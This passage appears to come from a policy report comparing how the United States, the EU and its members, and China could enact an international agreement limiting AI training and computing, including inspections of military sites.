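| Design | United States | EU and its members | China |
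|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-only agreement | A statute limiting companies' training runs | Changes to the AI Act's duties on model makers; Article 2(3) could stay | A law or ministry rules for companies; the military clauses could stay |
| Conduct limit | A Pentagon directive or, more durably, a statute | Orders or laws in each country; no change to the AI Act | An order from the Central Military Commission |
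| Computing limit for all owners | A statute that expressly binds federal agencies and admits inspectors | National laws opening defence sites, plus changes to the AI Act for companies | A law for companies and matching Commission rules for the PLA |
| General limit with capped exceptions | The same, plus a legal cap and reports to Congress | The same, plus a way to divide the cap if members share one | The same, plus an office that declares the PLA's exempt sites |

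The United States has often changed its laws to carry out treaties that affect industry. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 chemical weapons act and the Clean Air Act amendments that followed the ozone treaty. They add that the government could take privately owned chips for a public purpose if it paid fair compensation. To bind the government's own agencies, Congress would have to name them expressly and leave out any right to refuse inspectors.

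In Europe, national parliaments would have to do most of the work of putting the agreement into effect. The EU could extend the AI Act to models that companies train but never sell. France, however, would have to ratify the agreement and open its defence laboratories to inspectors under French law. The agreement should also specify which government is responsible when a French company trains a model in Sweden for the German army. The simplest rule would make all three governments responsible.

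China would need two sets of rules, one for companies and one for the PLA. The State Council's departments and the Central Military Commission could issue them jointly, as they did with the 2023 measures on research ethics. Both sets would have to override the state-secrets rules that now keep foreigners out. The Commission would also have to tell its base commanders when to admit inspectors and which rooms could stay locked.
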